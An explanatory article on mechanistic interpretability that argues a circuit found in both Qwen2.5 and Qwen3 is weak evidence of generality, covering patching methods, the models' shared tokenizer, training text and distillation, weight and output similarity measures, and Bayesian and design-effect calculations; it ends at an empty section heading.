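# Related language models as evidence: why a circuit found in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 has not been replicated twice

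## Circuits, model families and claims of generality

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the model's billions of weights, and nobody designs the resulting computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what that computation is. Researchers typically pick one narrow behaviour, such as telling which of two numbers is larger, and look for the few parts of one model that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them are a circuit. A finding about one model is of limited use, so researchers look for the same circuit in other models, and if they find it, they tend to draw conclusions about language models in general.

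How strongly a shared circuit supports a claim of generality depends on which models share it. Developers release models in series, and later models often inherit a good deal from earlier ones. Two related models may share a circuit because every model of their kind solves the task that way, or because they learned from much the same text.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at each position. At any depth, the vector at a position equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes a projection of that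 vector as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its own output.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and each one before it. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight each token gets. The head then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors and writes the result to the current position. The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means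 a more probable token.

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so any later component can use its output. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that could use its output. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, which makes 1,188 nodes, the count Li and Subramani (2026) give in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

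### What a circuit is

A circuit is a subgraph, usually small, of a model's computational graph that causally produces a given behaviour. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

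To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit still did most of the task, though it failed the hardest of their checks. They also found backup heads, which copy the name only when the regular copying heads are disabled. Deciding which components belong to a circuit is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even within one model. It also depends on the choice of nodes, since some researchers use individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks.

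### How researchers find circuits

The basic tool is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the internal activations from one run, and copies a chosen activation into the other run to see whether the answer changes. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:" (the clean prompt, where the right answer is "Yes") and the same prompt with the numbers swapped (the corrupt prompt). They patched clean activations into the corrupt run and scored each patch by a normalised logit difference. Take the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one in each of the three runs. Then

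effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the difference is +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupt one and −1 after the patch, the effect is 3/8, or about 0.38. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, Bhardia and colleagues measured 0.37 for head 5 and 0.20 for head 7. The next head on their list scored 0.07. Gaps like this lead researchers to say that a computation is located in a few heads.

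Two teams that patch the same model in opposite directions can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising (clean activations into a corrupt run), which tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, from noising (corrupt activations into a clean run), which tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose a late component works only when it gets the right input from both A and B. Restoring A alone then has no effect, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and that it doesn't support claims about prompts outside the distribution tested.

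Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, lets the change reach only one chosen receiver, so it separates direct influence from influence that passes through other heads. Bhardia and colleagues used it to find that head 12 of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-3B feeds both of the layer-24 heads just mentioned, with effects of about 0.15 and 0.10.

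Direct logit attribution measures how much one component adds to a token's logit, without intervening on the model. Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, a researcher can calculate this by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding column for a token such as "Yes". The method takes little compute, but it misses any effect a component has through later components.

Patching requires a separate model run for each component tested, and there are many more edges than nodes. Edge attribution patching instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in activation (corrupt minus clean) by the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph, and the researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms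 Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this recovered known circuits better overall than an earlier automated method, even though the estimates correlated only weakly with real patching scores (R² = 0.27) on the one small model where they compared the two. Later variants average the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs. Li and Subramani compared one of these variants with a different attribution method on the same models and tasks, and the two circuits for a given task shared on average only 23% of their combined components. A circuit therefore depends partly on the method used to find it, so anyone comparing models has to use the same method for each.

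### Architecture, family, generation, checkpoint

"Different models" can mean several things. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) supplies examples of most of them.

| Term | Meaning | Qwen example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | The design of the network, apart from what it learned | Dense or mixture-of-experts; type of attention; type of normalisation |
| Family | The models one developer releases under one name | Qwen |
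| Generation | One numbered release within a family | Qwen2.5, Qwen3 |
| Size | The number of parameters | 4B, 8B and 32B, in billions |
| Checkpoint | One particular set of trained weights | Qwen3-8B |
| Base model | A checkpoint after pre-training on text in bulk | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Instruction-tuned model | The same model after further training to follow requests | Qwen3-8B |

Models in the same family can have different architectures. Qwen3 comes in six dense sizes, in which every token passes through all the weights of each layer, and two mixture-of-experts sizes, in which each MLP layer is divided into 128 experts and each token passes through eight of them. In this respect, a dense Qwen3 model is closer in design to a dense model from another company than to a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model.

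Attention varies too. In multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key head and one value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed this design in *GQA* to make text generation faster. Qwen3-8B uses it, with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads.

Authors use "family" inconsistently, which can mislead readers who skim abstracts. Li and Subramani describe their five models as coming from three architecture families. Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 each contribute a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and the third family contributes only Qwen3-4B. Other authors use the word much more broadly, as the next source shows.

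### From several models to all of them

The inference at issue is roughly that a circuit found in three transformer models is general to transformers, or at least to transformers that can do the task. Few papers state this outright, but listing the models in an abstract encourages readers to conclude it.

Researchers have good reasons to want circuits found in one model to carry over to others. Activation patching and path patching require the researcher to overwrite activations during a run. Direct logit attribution and edge attribution patching require only reading the activations and, for edge attribution patching, the gradients. All of these methods need access to the weights. The companies with the most capable models mostly don't release them, so outside researchers work on open models, often small ones because the experiments are expensive, and hope that the results carry over. Researchers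 have had this hope since the field began studying language models. When GPT-3 already had 96 layers, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and said they aimed to find patterns that would later apply to larger models. If circuits do carry over, researchers can use a result on a 3-billion-parameter model to learn something about systems that millions of people use and that nobody outside the developer can inspect; otherwise, the result applies only to the model they studied.

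In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observed that the vast majority of research in the field had dealt with three model families: image models built on convolutional networks, text models based on BERT (an early Google transformer that reads a whole sentence at once), and text models based on GPT. They wrote that it was "a somewhat open question" how far the findings generalise beyond these. A family in this sense is far wider than a developer's product line, so Qwen, Llama and Gemma would all fall into the GPT group.

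Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between methods and conclusions that might transfer across architectures. Researchers had already applied several techniques developed on transformers to state space models, a rival design for language modelling, with some success. But most of the work concerns only transformers, so they argue that it does not show which observations are specific to a model. Comparing families could supply evidence for or against the universality hypothesis, the claim that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. Their worry about too little variety between architectures also applies among transformers, where a study can cover half a dozen checkpoints that come from very few separate origins.

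Bhardia and colleagues worked out their number-comparison circuit in Qwen2.5-3B and reported a similar structure in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They did not find it in the two models they tried from other developers, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. If they had tested only the Qwen models, they would have reported the circuit in four models out of four, across two generations and several sizes. That would have looked like strong evidence of generality, even though the two generations are related. The Qwen Team describe the dense Qwen3 architecture as similar to that of Qwen2.5, and they used Qwen2.5 models to write part of the text on which they trained Qwen3. The circuit can be counted as observed four times by checkpoint, twice by generation or once by developer, and a claim about transformers in general has much less support if the count is one than if it is four.

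## What Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have in common

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have similar designs and, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the same tokenizer. Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5 models extracted, cleaned or generated trillions of tokens of that text.

| | Qwen2.5 (dense) | Qwen3 (dense) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Grouped-query | Grouped-query |
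| Biases on queries, keys and values | Yes | No |
| Query-key normalisation | No | Yes |
| Position encoding | RoPE, base raised from 10,000 to 1,000,000 | The same |
| Tokenizer | 151,643 regular and 22 control tokens | The same tokenizer, 151,669 tokens in all |
| Pre-training text | 18 trillion tokens, 29 languages | 36 trillion tokens, 119 languages |
| Models that wrote some of the text | Qwen2, Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen2.5-Coder |
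| Post-training | Fine-tuning, then two stages of reinforcement learning | Four stages for the largest models, distillation for the smaller ones |

### Design and tokenizer

Training can only find circuits that the network can express, and it probably favours those that are easy to express. Two models with the same design may therefore learn the same circuit even from different text.

Both generations use grouped-query attention, but they group the heads differently. Qwen2.5-3B has 16 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so eight query heads share the same keys and values. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 query heads and eight key-value heads, so only two query heads share them. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads in the number-comparison circuit of Bhardia and colleagues were heads 5 and 7 of layer 24. Implementations usually group neighbouring heads, so these two probably have the same keys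 and values, and differ only in their queries and in what they write to the residual stream. With the same grouping, heads 5 and 7 of a Qwen3-1.7B layer would have separate keys and values.

The other changes to attention are small. A Qwen2.5 head adds a learned constant vector (a bias) to every query, key and value. To keep training stable, the team removed these biases from Qwen3 and added QK-Norm, which rescales each query and key to a standard size before the head compares them. A query bias lets a head favour certain earlier tokens whatever the current token is, and a Qwen3 head can get that effect only from the vectors in the residual stream. Neither change seems likely to stop a head from finding, say, an earlier copy of a name.

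Both generations encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between them depends on how far apart the two tokens are. In both, the Qwen team did most of the pre-training with a base frequency of 10,000, then raised it to 1,000,000 for longer documents, which slows the rotations. A head that attends a fixed distance back should therefore be about equally easy to learn in both generations.

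The tokenizer may matter more for a circuit that handles numbers. If a tokenizer splits "1987" into four digits, the model has to combine them before it can compare the number with another. Splitting it into "198" and "7" creates a different problem. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use the same byte-level tokenizer, and their vocabularies differ by only four tokens, which may be extra control tokens, so both generations face the same version of the task. The shared tokenizer also makes a shared circuit easier to notice, because a researcher can run the same prompts on both models and compare them token by token.

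### Training text

The Qwen Team describe Qwen3's training text as an expansion of Qwen2.5's, but they don't say how much of the older text they reused. If they used all 18 trillion of Qwen2.5's tokens once, those tokens make up half of Qwen3's 36 trillion. Qwen3 models of every size, however, learned from the same collection of text.

Qwen2.5 models helped to produce the new text in two ways. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, which also takes images, to extract text from PDF documents, then used Qwen2.5 to clean it up. This gave them trillions of additional tokens. They also had Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The team give no exact figures, but if each set has at least two trillion tokens and the two don't overlap, Qwen2.5 models extracted, cleaned up or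 wrote at least a ninth of Qwen3's training text. In a second stage of pre-training, on about 5 trillion tokens, the team increased the proportions of synthetic, science, code and reasoning text.

Earlier Qwen models also helped prepare the training data for Qwen2.5. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* explains that the team used Qwen2-Instruct models to score candidate text and sort it by subject. They then cut back on e-commerce, social media and entertainment, and added more technology and science. Two larger Qwen2 models generated text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team also added the training data of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, which later generated text for Qwen3.

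Shared text could lead to a shared circuit. If both models are trained on number comparisons from the same textbooks and in the same formats, they learn to predict the same answers from the same cues. Filtering has a weaker effect, but it applies to far more of the text. If a filter scores worked solutions highly, every model trained on its output learns from more of them.

Training on text written by an earlier model could also pass on that model's habits. Suppose Qwen2.5-Math tends to compare two numbers by finding the first digit that differs, and spells this out in its solutions. Qwen3 then learns to predict these solutions, and a circuit that compares digits in the same order would help it do so. But the text doesn't show which heads produced it, so Qwen3 could learn to write the same solutions by a different computation. Inherited text makes a shared circuit more likely, and the Qwen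 Team report no experiment that measures by how much.

### Post-training and distillation

The Qwen team also used Qwen2.5 models in Qwen3's post-training. For the largest Qwen3 models, the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to filter a set of difficult questions, discarding those whose answers are hard to check and those it could answer without writing out its reasoning. QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models the team developed from Qwen2.5, then generated candidate solutions, and a selection of these became Qwen3's first examples of long reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored some of Qwen3's responses against reference answers.

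Qwen3 could pick up habits from QwQ-32B's solutions in the same way as from the pre-training text. The scores are a weaker influence because a single score carries much less information than a page of reasoning. They reward responses that Qwen2.5 rates as correct, which may strengthen the computation behind those responses.

The six smaller Qwen3 models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and the mixture-of-experts 30B-A3B) have an additional link to one another. The team trained them by distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes two steps:

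1. The teacher writes responses, both with and without visible reasoning, and the student learns to reproduce them.
2. The student writes its own responses. At each token, training brings its probabilities closer to those of the teacher, which is either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The second step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the remaining gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which is zero when they agree. The student learns more from these probabilities than it could from text. If the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the student learns both numbers, not only that the teacher would probably write "Yes". The whole procedure took about a tenth of the GPU time of the four-stage process.

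Two student models distilled from closely related teachers learn to match those teachers' confidence and mistakes. Judging by their names, the two Qwen3 models in which Bhardia and colleagues found their circuit are distilled models, not base models. Distillation came after pre-training, so a researcher can check whether it matters by looking for the circuit in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. If the circuit is already there, distillation didn't create it, though the shared pre-training text still could have.

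### Whether Qwen3 began from Qwen2.5's weights

Copying weights would be the most direct way to pass on a circuit. A developer can start training a new model from an old one's weights, so that the new model begins with all the old circuits. The Qwen Team don't say in their account of Qwen3's pre-training whether they started from random weights or from Qwen2.5's.

Qwen3 probably wasn't made by simply copying Qwen2.5's weights, because the networks have different shapes. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 query heads each, while Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 each. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, and Qwen3-14B has 40. No dense Qwen3 model matches any open-weight Qwen2.5 model in both layers and heads, so the team would have had to add, remove or reshape parts to reuse the weights. Developers sometimes do this, so Qwen3 could still have started from Qwen2.5's weights.

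### Relatedness in the weights

Researchers can also look for signs of common origin in the released weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, propose a score called Trace, which compares how the size of the weight matrices varies from layer to layer. For one matrix W with singular values σ₁ to σₙ (the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions), they compute

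t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

This equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of W, so it measures the matrix's overall size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one of seven types of matrix (query, key, value and output in the attention heads, and three in the MLP) and compute t for every layer. This gives a list of numbers for each model.
2. If the models differ in depth, stretch the shorter list to the length of the longer one by interpolation.
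3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.
4. Repeat for the other six types and average the seven correlations.

A score near 1 means the matrices grow and shrink at the same relative depths in both models. Chen and colleagues computed the score for pairs of models whose relationship they knew, and separately for four pairs that each contain one Qwen2.5 model and one Qwen3 model.

| Pair | Trace |
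| --- | --- |
| A base model and a further-trained version of it | 0.997 or higher |
| Same generation, different size (mean of 10 pairs) | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B | 0.576 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 (mean of the four pairs) | 0.479 |
| Independent origin (mean of 27 pairs) | 0.311 |

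On average, the two generations are less alike than two sizes of the same generation and more alike than models from different developers. All four scores are far below 0.997, which counts against the idea that Qwen3 is just Qwen2.5 with more training. The test isn't exact, because the models in each further-trained pair have the same shape, unlike the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

The cross-generation scores vary widely around their average. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B score 0.310, almost exactly the mean for models of independent origin, so this score alone does not suggest that they come from the same developer. Qwen2.5-7B is closer to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.352, and to Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, at 0.585. The score with Yi-6B is higher than three of the four cross-generation scores.

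The scores of known relatives and unrelated models generally overlap. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, score 0.622, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B score only 0.522. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-generation pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Theirs was 0.850, much better than the two earlier methods they tried (0.655 and 0.256) but too low to establish whether any single pair is related.

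Some scores are also fragile. Adding a little random noise to the weights lowered the score for Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029, but barely changed the scores for the same-generation Qwen pairs. The mean of 0.479 comes from only four cross-generation pairs, so it is a rough indication that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are related. It doesn't mean that a result in Qwen3 counts for about half of a new result.

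Trace can't show that two models have the same circuit. If you randomly shuffle the numbers within each of a model's matrices, the sum of squares in every matrix stays the same, so the shuffled model has a Trace of exactly 1 with the original. Yet it has lost every circuit and can no longer produce a sensible sentence. A low score doesn't rule out a shared circuit either, because a circuit may involve only a handful of heads out of a thousand or more, while Trace depends on the sum of squares of whole matrices.

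A finer measure from the same paper, subspace alignment, compares the directions in which corresponding matrices act and focuses on those that agree least. It only works on models of the same shape, so it can't compare Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, but Chen and colleagues used it to compare versions of the same model. Storing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B as four-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, lowered the alignment with the original to 0.357. Models compressed this way still do most of what they did before, so a large change in this measure needn't mean a large change in what the model computes.

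### Relatedness in the outputs

An older approach compares what models write rather than their weights. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics that compares populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. It treats a model as a population, the opening of a text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene.

They cut short passages from a mathematics dataset and a programming dataset at a random point, and asked each model to continue each one many times. They settled on 128 openings and 32 continuations of each as a good compromise between cost and precision. Models with different tokenizers may split the same word differently, so the researchers compared the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token. The similarity of two models is then

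S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the proportions of a given continuation in the two models, and each sum runs over all openings and all continuations. Suppose there is one opening with two continuations. The first model chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, and the second chooses each half the time. The top of the fraction is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, the bottom is √(0.625 × 0.5) ≈ 0.559, and S is about 0.89. The distance between the models is −log S, which is zero when the proportions agree. From the table of distances, a standard algorithm called neighbour joining builds a family tree by repeatedly linking two models, or groups of models, that are close to each other compared with their distance from the rest.

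Yax and colleagues tested this on 111 open and 45 closed models. The method recovered the correct tree from the mathematics passages for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had published their ancestry. With the programming passages, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. In the full tree, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups, while OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from three different developers, were mixed together. The researchers link this mixing to training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If they are right, the method detects shared text even between models from different developers.

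The distances also predicted about half of the variation in benchmark scores between models, which suggests that two models may look related partly because they are equally capable. The study predates Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so it gives no distance between them.

Neither similar weights nor similar outputs establish that two models share a circuit. Two models may compute the same answer in different ways, and even a single model may do so on different occasions. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads help produce the answer when the heads that normally produce it are disabled.

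### Qwen3.5: the same family name, a different architecture

In Qwen3.5, the Qwen Team kept the family name but replaced most of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a study that adapts these models to a different way of generating text, reports that Qwen3.5-2B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, while Qwen3.5-9B has 24 and 8. All 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B are attention layers. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B uses full attention only in layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23.

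A Gated DeltaNet layer processes text from left to right and keeps a running summary, called its state, in a fixed-size matrix that stores values under keys. At each new token, the layer scales down the old contents, erases part of what it had stored under a similar key and writes the new value in its place. An attention head, by contrast, has separate access to every earlier token. Gated DeltaNet layers have no attention weights (*TokenGate*, 2026), so a researcher can't measure how much weight such a layer gives to the first number in "Is 1987 > 1923?"

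The remaining attention layers also differ from those of Qwen3. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists a configuration for Qwen3.5 in which RoPE rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions and has a base of 10 million. The switch to mostly Gated DeltaNet layers looks lasting, since *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a later model that also has three of them for every attention layer.

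Researchers can still intervene on hybrid models, but they have to examine two routes for information, attention and the recurrent state. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) gave a hybrid model company filings that contained a single risk disclosure and measured how far the disclosure moved the model's investment judgment. Replacing the recurrent state with one from a matching filing without the disclosure removed about two-thirds of the effect, even though the attention layers could still reach the original passage. Putting a state that contained the disclosure into a run without it restored nearly half of the effect. Blocking attention to the passage had an effect of similar size. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 carry information between tokens only through attention, so a head that does this has no exact counterpart in three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers.

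## Why agreement between related models counts for less

Suppose a researcher works out a circuit in Qwen2.5-3B, finds it again in a Qwen3 model, and concludes that transformers in general have it. The argument for discounting the second finding goes like this:

1. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share a tokenizer, most of their design and probably a good deal of training text.
2. Something on that list could by itself produce the circuit in both models.
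3. The researcher should therefore expect to find the circuit in Qwen3 even if no other developer's models have it.
4. A result that is equally likely under two explanations gives no reason to prefer either.

So the finding in Qwen3 supports "Qwen models have this circuit" about as much as it supports "transformers have this circuit".

The Qwen Team's reports establish most of step 1, and step 4 is elementary probability. Step 2 is more open to dispute. It requires only that the shared tokenizer or text could plausibly have produced the circuit, not that they did. Someone who thinks a transformer has no other way to do the task would reject this step, but they would need to support that view with something other than the finding in Qwen3, such as a mathematical proof or results from unrelated models.

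### Three explanations for one circuit

A small calculation shows how large the discount can be. Take three explanations for a circuit found in Qwen2.5-3B:

- **Checkpoint quirk:** this particular set of weights has the circuit, perhaps because of its random starting point.
- **Family trait:** Qwen models tend to have it, because of something they share.
- **General:** transformers that can do the task tend to have it.

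We assign each explanation a probability of one third before anyone looks at a second model. For each one, we then set how likely a search of that model is to succeed if the explanation is true. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Chance of finding the circuit in Qwen3 | Chance of finding it in Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint quirk | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Family trait | 0.9 | 0.2 |
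| General | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The low values are above zero because two models can develop similar circuits by coincidence, and a researcher with a loose standard for "the same circuit" will sometimes see a match that isn't there. The high values are below one because a search can miss a circuit.

By Bayes' rule, each explanation's updated probability is its starting probability times the chance of the actual result if that explanation is true, rescaled so that the updated probabilities add up to 1. The starting probabilities are equal here, so they cancel. After a success in Qwen3, the probability of "general" is 0.9 / (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.45.

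| Result | Checkpoint quirk | Family trait | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No second model yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Found in Qwen3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Found in Llama | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Found in both | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Not found in Qwen3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Not found in Llama | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Found in Qwen3, not in Llama | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

A success in Qwen3 raises the probability of "general" from 0.33 to 0.45, but it raises "family trait" by the same amount, so the two remain equally likely. Only "checkpoint quirk" becomes less likely. After three successes in Qwen models, "checkpoint quirk" is below 0.01 and "general" is just under 0.50, which it can never pass on evidence from Qwen alone. A single success in Llama would instead raise "general" from 0.33 to 0.69, because that result is 4.5 times as likely if the circuit is general as if it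 is a family trait.

If the researcher looks for the circuit in Qwen3 and doesn't find it, the probability of "general" drops to 0.10, because a circuit that doesn't carry over to the next generation of the same family probably won't turn up everywhere else. Testing a sibling first makes sense because the test is easy to run and a negative result can save the researcher from adapting the experiment to Llama. A failure in Llama lowers "general" slightly more, to 0.06, but leaves the other two explanations equally probable.

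Searches for Bhardia and colleagues' number-comparison circuit succeeded three more times in Qwen models and failed twice outside the family. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability is 0.97 that the circuit is a family trait and 0.02 that it is general. These probabilities are too extreme, because the calculation assumes that a search in Llama or Gemma would find a general circuit nine times out of ten and that the two searches fail independently. Both could fail for the same reason if the method has trouble with models that arrange the same computation differently.

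### How many models a group of siblings is worth

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed people in clusters, such as several households in one street. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth interview in a street adds less information than the first in a new street. Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a design effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of interviews per cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same cluster.

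The formula follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each of n models yields one number, such as the strength of a circuit, or 1 if the circuit is present and 0 if it isn't. Call the variance of that number s². If the models are independent, their average has variance s²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the pairs contribute covariances as well, and the variance becomes

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

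The second factor is the design effect. To get the effective number of models, ask how many independent models would give an average with the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the results from n models have pairwise correlation r, they count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. This equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. Four related models with r = 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2 independent models. Adding more related models barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

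Didenko and colleagues measured the cultural values that twenty language models express. They gave each model 225 short scenarios and repeated each one at least 30 times, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The repeats were almost identical, an extreme case of dependence between observations. Counting them separately would have turned 225 observations into 6,750 and made the standard error about 5.5 times too small (roughly the square root of 30). They instead averaged the repeats for each scenario and analysed the 225 averages.

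Pseudoreplication, a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, means treating related measurements as if they were independent. An ecologist who fertilises one field, leaves another alone and measures twenty plants in each has forty measurements, but only one fertilised field. If that field is also wetter, all twenty of its plants will be misleading in the same way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same mistake in psychological research on language models, where a researcher draws 1,000 completions from one model, analyses them as 1,000 independent participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports effect sizes instead of p-values because treating 64 overlapping subsamples of the data as independent pushed the p-values far below 0.05.

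Whether something counts as a replicate depends on the claim. That same study repeated one of its measurements on Gemma-3-1B with three random seeds and got nearly the same curve each time. This is good evidence that the curve isn't an accident of the seed, but it could still be peculiar to Gemma-3-1B, because all three runs used that model. The same problem arises when Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are used to support a claim about transformers. A result found in both isn't peculiar to one of them, but if Qwen's tokenizer is responsible for it, both models will be misleading in the same way.

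Real panels usually include both related and unrelated models, like Bhardia and colleagues' panel of four Qwen models and two others. We assume r = 0.8 between any two Qwen models and no correlation between other pairs.

| Models | Effective number |
| --- | --- |
| Four siblings | 1.2 |
| Four siblings and two unrelated models, equal weights | 2.3 |
| One sibling and two unrelated models, equal weights | 3.0 |
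| Four siblings and two unrelated models, best weights | 3.2 |

The equal-weight figure comes from summing the variances and covariances of all six models. With s² = 1, the six variances add up to 6, and the covariances of the twelve ordered sibling pairs add up to 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. Dividing the total of 15.6 by 6² gives a variance of 0.433, the same as averaging 2.3 independent models.

An equal-weight average of all six models is less precise than an average of three that keeps only one Qwen model, because it gives Qwen two-thirds of the weight although the four Qwen models together carry only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Anything peculiar to Qwen then dominates the result. The best weighting gives each Qwen model about 0.09 and each unrelated model about 0.31, so Qwen as a whole gets 37%. With these weights, the six models carry as much information as 3.2 independent ones,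 so the three extra Qwen models add only 0.2.

The choice of weights also changes the headline result: the number-comparison circuit has a success rate of 67% by checkpoint and 33% by developer.

All of this depends on r, and the value of 0.8 is invented. In principle, r is the share of the variance between models that comes from differences between families. If a circuit's strength has a variance of 4 between families and 1 within each family, then r = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. This measures how much models in the same family differ from the average transformer in the same way. If a circuit is general, the agreement it produces across all families is part of that average and doesn't count towards r.

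To estimate r, a researcher needs several families with several models each. If every model has the circuit, there is no variation from which to estimate r. In Bhardia and colleagues' panel only Qwen contributed more than one model, so any estimate of how much siblings vary would rest on one family. Even larger panels are small for the statistical methods involved. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule that corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, and note that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. The formula is most useful for trying out several values of r. With four siblings, r = 0.3 gives about 2.1 models and r = 0.5 gives 1.6, so even moderate relatedness reduces the effective size of the panel by around half.

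### The same problem among peoples, species and languages

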